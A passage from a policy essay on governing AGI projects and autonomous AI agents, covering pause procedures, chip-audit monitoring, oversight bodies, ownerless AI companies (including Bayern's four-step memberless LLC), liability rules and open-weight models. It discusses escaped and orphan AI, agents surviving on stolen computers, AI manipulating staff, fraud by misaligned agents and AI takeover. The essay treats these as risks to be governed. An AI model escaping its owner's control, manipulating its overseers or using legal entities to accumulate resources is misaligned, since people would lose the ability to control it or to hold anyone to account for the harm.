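| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty | Survives, because it can be separate from the AGI project |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how far AI may speed up the work | Needs a common rule for every company |

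Before the United States set up a system for reporting urgent intelligence, a warning took nine and a half hours to reach the White House. Within a year, the system had cut this to under an hour. The project could adapt this system for AI emergencies. It would be less useful to private companies, because their warnings would have to reach several competitors as well as the government.

Engineers could order a pause because they would probably see a problem first. A designated colleague, kept away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them, would carry out the order. Within hours, the case would go to the board, which would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through that colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection for switching it off. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an engineer might order pauses to sabotage the project,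 so longer ones would need senior approval.

Before each major step, from the start of training to giving the model new permissions, the technical staff would have to show the board that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Nobody can yet make a conclusive safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so the rule would probably mean long pauses. A company under the same rule would risk bankruptcy if its rivals weren't bound by it. A government wouldn't face that risk, but it would have to accept that China might not pause.

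Her reason for limiting automated research is that if AI makes development 30 times faster, people may need to do 30 times as much checking to keep up. Amodei's waiting period addresses the same problem, and a regulator can check a delay from outside more easily than the pace of research. The board could use a more precise limit because it would be inside the project and could see what each AI was doing.

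Companies would find the crisis office the hardest feature to replace. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping it separate from the teams building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates China's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. A chief executive is also tempted to exaggerate a rival's progress, but has no intelligence service to correct the mistake.

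### Intelsat and the companies outside it

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which several countries owned together. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. A private American company, COMSAT, managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites. The system covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

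Countries voted in proportion to their expected use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. On 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least some European countries had to agree. If the countries did not agree within 60 days on matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Those three countries could supply that, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it.

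Similar votes could give allies some influence over AGI, but only over systems the joint project controls. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried on outside it, Germany's vote would not affect them. Intelsat had an easier task because the US government acted before AT&T, the dominant telephone company, could build the private monopoly that officials expected. AI companies already have the technology and the customers. MacAskill's nine-country plan for Forethought would deal with this by ending frontier training in member countries outside the project and hiring the companies as contractors.

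A project that left its rivals in place could still offer allies research and computing power, but it would lose the monopoly that lets it slow down. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001. Privatisation was reasonable for a telephone service, but an AGI project under similar pressure might drop its safety rules to keep up.

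The Intelsat agreement was temporary, and its 1973 replacement capped the American vote at 40 per cent. MacAskill's draft treaty also calls for a permanent arrangement, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The precedent is less reassuring for AGI, because in 1973 the United States still needed foreign countries to use the satellites and build ground stations. A country that controlled AGI might need its allies much less, so the allies should settle the voting rules before the project builds AGI.

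### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and he doesn't assume the same owner for all of them. Domestic regulation and an international agency supervise whoever trains frontier AI. The third institution controls who can buy the chips, and the fourth would train frontier AI itself.

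Domestic regulation would start by requiring companies to notify the government of large training runs. Later, they might need approval before training and again before release. A company that refused to comply couldn't buy enough advanced chips. Belfield suggests finding undeclared training by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that answers late may be busy with something else. Suppose a company secretly trains on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, and a busy chip always answers late. An auditor who challenged 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

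The auditor's challenges would work mathematically the same way in a military data centre, but the auditor would need the army's permission to send them. A regulator also could not credibly threaten to withhold chips from a laboratory owned by the same government. Domestic regulation therefore works best with private owners. Belfield expects frontier training to involve only 5 to 10 large companies, which makes them easy to monitor. He accepts that the case for the institutions he proposes would weaken if training became much cheaper or developers could spread it over many sites.

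The second institution, an International AI Agency, would check that each country's regulation worked, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It could operate whether developers were private or state-owned, but the nuclear precedent suggests it might struggle to inspect the leading powers. The treaty against spreading nuclear weapons recognises five nuclear-armed states, and they choose which of their own sites to open to inspectors. If the United States and China treated their AGI laboratories as weapons sites, the agency would be unable to inspect the laboratories that mattered most.

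A Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the best chips to any country without agency-approved regulation. It doesn't depend on who owns the AI, because a foreign ministry needs chips as much as a foreign company does. It would put little pressure on the United States, which has great influence over the chip supply.

The last institution, the US-led partnership of allies and companies, would begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. If the companies preferred to stay independent, the partnership would become one more competitor, but the other three institutions could go ahead without it.

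### Which proposals survive

| Proposal | Private companies | One government's project | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Works, but weakly for catastrophes | Mostly fails | Immunity for policy decisions |
| Compulsory insurance | Could work | Fails | The government bears its own losses |
| California's SB 53 | Works | Fails for a federal laboratory | A state can't regulate a federal agency |
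| EU AI Act | Works for civilian uses | Works for civilian uses only | It exempts purposes, not owners |
| Voluntary frameworks | Weak | Can become orders, which leaders can waive | Nobody outside enforces them |
| Whistleblower laws | Work in part | Weaken | Classification |
| Outside testing and evaluators | Work by consent, or better by law | Weaken | The owner decides what is secret |
| A 60 to 90 day wait | Works if a regulator enforces it | Works unless the president suspends it | One executive runs both sides |
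| The seven safety features | About half survive as regulation | Work if Congress protects them | Companies compete and can't conduct diplomacy |
| Intelsat for AGI | Weakens unless companies become contractors | Fails without other governments | Votes cover only the joint project |
| Belfield's domestic regulation | Works | Weakens | The regulator and developer share a master |
| International AI Agency | Works | Depends on letting inspectors in | Military secrecy |
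| Secure Chips Agreement | Works | Works, except against suppliers | It controls chips, not owners |
| Allied partnership | Needs companies to join | Fails without allies | It is itself a kind of owner |

Supporters of a government project can answer that different parts of a state can check one another. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress gave the job of regulating it to a new commission. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that commission as one model for the AGI board, whose decisions would be legally binding. A second model, the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department can reject.

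Inspectors general already have the legal power to read their agencies' records and demand evidence. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees those reports within 60 days, apart from the secret parts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines during the pandemic. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough AI expertise, so she suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescues of 2008.

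This answer is convincing on access but less so on independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. That June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. A president who wanted to hurry an AGI project could try to do the same to its board. The comparisons of public and private polluters also suggested that government bodies are harder to punish than companies when they break the rules.

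Legislators can investigate secret programmes, but they tend to be slow. The Senate Intelligence Committee began studying the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2009, seven years after the interrogations started, and published a summary in 2014. Before publication, the CIA admitted that its staff had improperly searched the committee's computer files. The study exposed serious abuses, which supports the view that Congress can check even an intelligence agency. But an AGI project might go from useful research assistants to uncontrollable AI in much less than five years.

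Courts can also handle secret evidence. Since 1978 a special court has approved surveillance for foreign intelligence after hearing classified evidence, usually from the government alone. A similar court could approve dangerous training runs, with an independent lawyer to argue against each request. In ordinary courts, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and excluding it sometimes ends the case.

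These replacements would work best if the project needed approval before each step, so that nobody had to discover a violation afterwards. Congress could make funding for each training run conditional on the board's approval. A president might still dismiss the board, but the project would run out of money without a new one. Congress could also require Senate consent for new members and bar acting members from voting to release the funds.

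## Rules that need an identifiable owner, applied to open or self-directed AI

If a regulator finds a dangerous model at a company, it can write to the directors, fine the company or get a court order to switch the model off. Each requires someone who can receive the order, has the power to carry it out and has something to lose by refusing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run the model and the developer can't stop them. If an AI agent acts for nobody, the regulator may have no one to send the order to.

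*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) takes the terms "escaped" and "orphan" AI from researchers at Google DeepMind. An escaped AI acts beyond its owner's control, while an orphan AI has lost its principal, the person it acted for. Victims of an escaped AI can still sue its owner, even though the owner can't switch it off, but an orphan AI has no owner to sue.

| Rule | Whom it needs | If the weights are public | If an agent has no accountable principal |
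|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An applicant whom officials can refuse | Reaches the developer before release and businesses afterwards, but few private users | Nobody applies, though banks and cloud companies could turn away unlicensed agents |
| Fine | Someone with money | The developer may be abroad or have little money | Works only if officials find the agent's funds |
| Tax | Someone with income | Reaches businesses that profit from the model | Has to come from the agent's customers |
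| Lawsuit | A defendant whom victims can name | The user, if anyone can find them, and perhaps the developer | No defendant |
| Shutdown order | Someone who can switch the system off | Each holder separately | Whoever owns the computers, if anyone knows which they are |

The law can sometimes be enforced without first identifying an owner. Some American payers must withhold 24 per cent of a payment for tax if the recipient gives no taxpayer number. A creditor can have a ship arrested in port before finding out who owns it. Similar rules could apply to an AI agent's bank balance or rented server, but seizing one server would not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

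### A company with no human member

An agent could also have a legal identity but no human owner. American law already permits this, according to Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, bases his argument on the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are its "members", and its operating agreement can change most of the usual rules. The method has four steps:

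1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement gives legal force to the decisions of a particular piece of software.
3. The agreement cancels the default rule that an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member.
4. The person withdraws, and the LLC continues with no members.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. It has title to its assets, the software controls them, and no human has a right to the income. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model statute that contains the 90-day rule and, in Bayern's reading, lets the agreement remove it.

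One objection is that a court would call this result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern replies that it is unclear who would bring the case. Someone who sold a house to such an LLC has been paid, and has no good claim to get the house back just because software decided to buy it. A court would also struggle to draw a line, because the software would be almost as free if the LLC kept one member who had promised never to change the agreement, or thousands who could act only if they all agreed.

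Government Technology reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because the state's rules have various "human touches". That objection doesn't apply to Bayern's method, in which a human starts the company and then leaves. Banks are a bigger obstacle, because American banks normally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it.

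Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, fears that such companies would help people evade responsibility, commit crimes and escape democratic control, and wants the law to prevent them, according to Brensing's summary. Brensing thinks newer rules on disclosing companies' real owners have partly addressed these concerns. The rules have done less in the United States than Brensing's view suggests, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from the main disclosure requirement.

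### Telling agents apart

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, begins with an invented case. In 2030 a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection to that network.

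Arbel and colleagues think the law would need both "thin" and "thick" identity for AI. Thin identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human, while thick identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with consistent goals. Without thick identity, a penalty might fall on the wrong agent and deter nobody. They compare an AI's owner to an employer whose worker turns violent. The employer may have been careful and had no warning, so the law also punishes the worker, who knew the plan and could have stopped.

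The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an AI's action legally counts as the A-corp's only with that certificate. The AI manager can give other AIs narrower permissions. The certificate leads to the registered owners, which makes thin identity straightforward.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone imposing it. The manager needs the A-corp's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers share control with the wrong AIs waste their resources and disappear, so the ones that remain are those that act consistently.

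The A-corp suits open weights well because the certificate belongs to the company, not the model. A bank could check an agent built on a downloaded model as easily as one built on Claude. Criminals wouldn't register, though. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and would require registration for access to things such as American markets and computing power. Agents that survive on stolen computers, as in rogue replication, would still be outside the system, but they would have more trouble getting legal work.

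### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, may test a form similar to the A-corp. A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with exactly one member and an AI agent as its manager. AICs would at first exist only in a 30-month trial, during which they could do business with organisations but not individual consumers. Applicants would have to swear that they can switch off their agent, and an official could order an AIC dissolved on reasonable suspicion of harmful or illegal conduct.

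John Nay, who founded the company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez support the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a ban would fail and the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous networks, while an AIC would give victims a clear target for their claims. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits applicants. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this overlap "the catch". Company taxes and fees also supply about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, which reports that legislators won't consider the bill until 2027.

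The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that it aims to protect owners from liability for what the AI does, but the text may not achieve this. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $1 million, and an AIC with $3 million in assets does $50 million of damage. Under one clause, the member would owe nothing if the AIC had enough capital when it acted, and victims would share the $3 million. This protection does not apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

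But another clause requires the member to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities plus the minimum capital, and creditors can enforce this. Read literally, that clause would require the member to contribute another $48 million. Legislators should settle which clause prevails before anyone relies on either. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether the AIC would protect its owner.

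Another gap in the draft is that it bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC but allows an ordinary LLC to be one. If Bayern is right that an LLC can exist without members, the chain of ownership might end in an LLC that nobody owns. The committee could reject such an applicant, and the member has to name a human representative, but a representative isn't an owner with money to lose.

### Argentina's invitation and retreat

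On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a company-law bill that would allow firms to operate entirely through AI. President Javier Milei defended it in an article headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself". He argued that limited liability had made major economic innovation possible for human companies and that AI-run companies need it too, as Forrest and Caravello recount in *The Personhood Predicament*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that legal status for such companies could give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems.

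The bill required an automated company to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and to pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Arbel and his co-authors approve of that liability rule. But a victim would first have to find out which company's agents were responsible, and the bill did not provide for a registry, digital keys or disclosure of the real owners. Arbel and his co-authors think Harari's objection is right about companies like these, but they also think registration and revocable keys would answer it.

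In June Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. By August the government had reversed its position, and Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible natural or legal person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The final wording was still open. A "legal person" can be another company, so the rule guarantees a responsible human only if the law requires one at the end of the chain of companies.

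### Bans on AI personhood

By contrast, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have laws in force that deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law dates from 2022 and also covers animals and the natural environment. Tennessee changed its legal definition of "person" in 2026 to exclude AI, software and machines.

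Ohio's bill would declare AI non-sentient and stop it from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. It would also make the owner or user who directed an AI responsible for any harm. The bill had stalled in committee by June 2026, and Forrest and Caravello thought it probably would not pass.

The four laws change little for now, because AI had no legal rights anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognising any. They also leave open whether software can run a company that is itself a legal person, so they don't clearly prevent Bayern's LLC. Ohio's ban on AI managers would come closer to preventing it, but Ohio's liability rule is written for AI that somebody directed, so it doesn't fit an orphan AI that nobody directs.

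AI Frontiers argues that broad bans on AI personhood are premature because some form of legal status might later help hold advanced agents accountable. It favors narrow bans on particular rights, such as voting, and warns that laws are hard to undo. That is true, but a ban would probably be easier to reverse than a grant of personhood, because after a grant, AI-run companies would own property and could pay lobbyists and lawyers to defend their status.

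### Who pays for harm

| Proposal or law | Who pays first | When a human or parent company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | The LLC | Not as a member, because there are none |
| A-corp | The A-corp | If the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Delaware's AIC | The AIC | After fraud or wilful lawbreaking, if the member knew or should have known that the AIC was straying from its purpose, or if it had too little capital |
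| Argentina's bill in May | The automated company | The liability rule covers only the company's assets |
| Argentina's plan in August | The automated company | A responsible person answers for it, on terms still undecided |
| Ohio's bill | The owner or user who directed the AI | Always |
| Idaho, Utah and Tennessee laws | Whoever is liable under existing law | Depends on the case |

Brensing proposes another arrangement, in which an AI acts through an operating company owned by a human-controlled holding company. The holding company would bear ultimate liability, so victims could claim against more than the AI's own funds, though still only up to what the holding company owned.

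Ohio's rule would give owners the strongest reason to be careful, but victims would get nothing if the owner was bankrupt or impossible to find. With a compulsory pool of capital, they would get something even then. A state could combine the two by requiring the company to hold capital and making the owner liable for any damages beyond it, though fewer owners would then want to use the new form.

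### Whether legal standing would restrain a misaligned AI

Supporters of legal standing for AI argue that an agent with its own goals needs money and computing power, so the threat of losing them can influence its behaviour. The threat can work even if the agent isn't conscious and doesn't care about the law.

Suppose an A-corp could earn $2 million from a fraud, with a 30 per cent chance that a court finds out and takes everything it owns. If it owns $10 million, the expected loss is $3 million and the fraud isn't worthwhile. If its owners have already withdrawn $8 million, the expected loss is only $600,000 and the fraud pays. Delaware's draft addresses this by forbidding the AIC to pay its member if the payment would leave the AIC short of capital.

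The threat is also weaker if the agent can start again. Caravello asks whether people would be satisfied if the responsible agent were shut down and a new one took its place. If a copy with the same goals can run another company, the agent has lost some money but those goals may still be achieved.

Legal penalties could discourage misaligned agents from fraud and theft, but they would do very little against the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because an AI that expected to take over a country would have no reason to fear its courts. Legal personhood might even make a takeover easier, since a legal person can borrow money, buy land and hire people while it prepares. AI Frontiers also raises the possibility that a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" and, if they could vote, gain political power through them.

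Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering the economy anyway, and that it is better for them to act under names and with assets the law can reach. This is a good answer for online work, which an agent can do from an anonymous account, but a less convincing one for factories and land, which are much harder to acquire without legal status.

The other main objection is that these companies would protect their human owners. Jenkins asks why anyone would want a legal form designed to "protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. An owner who takes the profits but can lose only a small deposit has reason to approve risky agents and supervise them little. An economy of A-corps could then resemble Critch's production web, with humans as shareholders who no longer understand or direct what they own. Competition would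 eliminate A-corps that waste resources, but not necessarily those that harm outsiders.

### Chips, computing and Chinese open models

Rules for open-weight models work best before release, while only the developer has the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a foreign developer of a general-purpose model to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts open models unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. When the requirement applies, regulators have someone to question and fine, though neither the representative nor the developer can undo a release.

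After a model's release, limits on computing apply to the owners of data centres instead. These limits do more to restrict how many copies someone can run than to stop them running the model at all. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 agents. A criminal with one server would be almost impossible to notice. Someone who wanted 100,000 agents would need 16,000 chips, and would probably have to rent them from companies that could check the customer's identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies check their foreign customers' identities.

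Computing limits are more useful against a large population of escaped agents than against a single attacker with a dangerous model. If one copy is enough to help design a biological weapon, limiting the number of copies offers little protection. Customer checks also fail when agents run on stolen computers or in a country that refuses to cooperate.

A government could also restrict who uses open models from a rival country. The United States, for example, could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and support American open models to replace them.

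Such a ban would be enforceable because the government can identify contractors and power companies, and they have contracts to lose. A contractor might still use a Chinese model without knowing it if a supplier had retrained the model and sold it under another name, so the rule would need to make suppliers disclose which models they had built on. The ban would reduce the risk that a hidden flaw in a Chinese model damages a power grid, but it would do nothing about a criminal who downloads the same model, because it would cover only contractors and power companies.

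American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they would be no easier to recall than Chinese ones. The policy would therefore deal with reliance on a rival state much better than with misuse.

### Sharing a windfall that no company collects

Plans to share the wealth from AI often assume that one or a few companies will collect it. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends, as Alaska's oil-funded one has done since 1982.

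Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion a year to its users and costs $100 billion to run, and that companies have promised to give away 20 per cent of any profit above $100 billion. All the figures are invented.

| | One closed company | A hundred companies hosting an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Total charged to users | $500 billion | $110 billion |
| Profit per company | $400 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Collected under the windfall clause | $60 billion | Nothing |
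| Value left with users | $500 billion | $890 billion |

With the open model, the windfall clause collects nothing because competition has already passed most of the gains to users. That is better for users as a group, but each benefits according to how much they use AI. A business that replaces its staff with a free model may gain a lot, while the people it dismissed gain little.

A government could still raise money by taxing other things. In the example, a 10 per cent tax on the hosting companies' sales would raise $11 billion if prices and demand didn't change. Ordinary taxes on consumption and company profits would also collect some of the gains. A stake in the model's developer would earn little, but if chips, electricity or land remained scarce, their owners might make the large profits, and a public fund could hold shares in those businesses.

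An AI-run company with no members could owe tax like any other company, but it would have no shareholders to receive dividends, so its remaining profit could accumulate indefinitely under the software's control. Some ownerless property already passes to the state, as when the Crown takes the assets of a dissolved company in England. A state could apply the same principle to an orphan AI and put its money into a public fund. But if the assets included the weights and servers, the state would also gain custody of the AI and a financial reason to keep it running.
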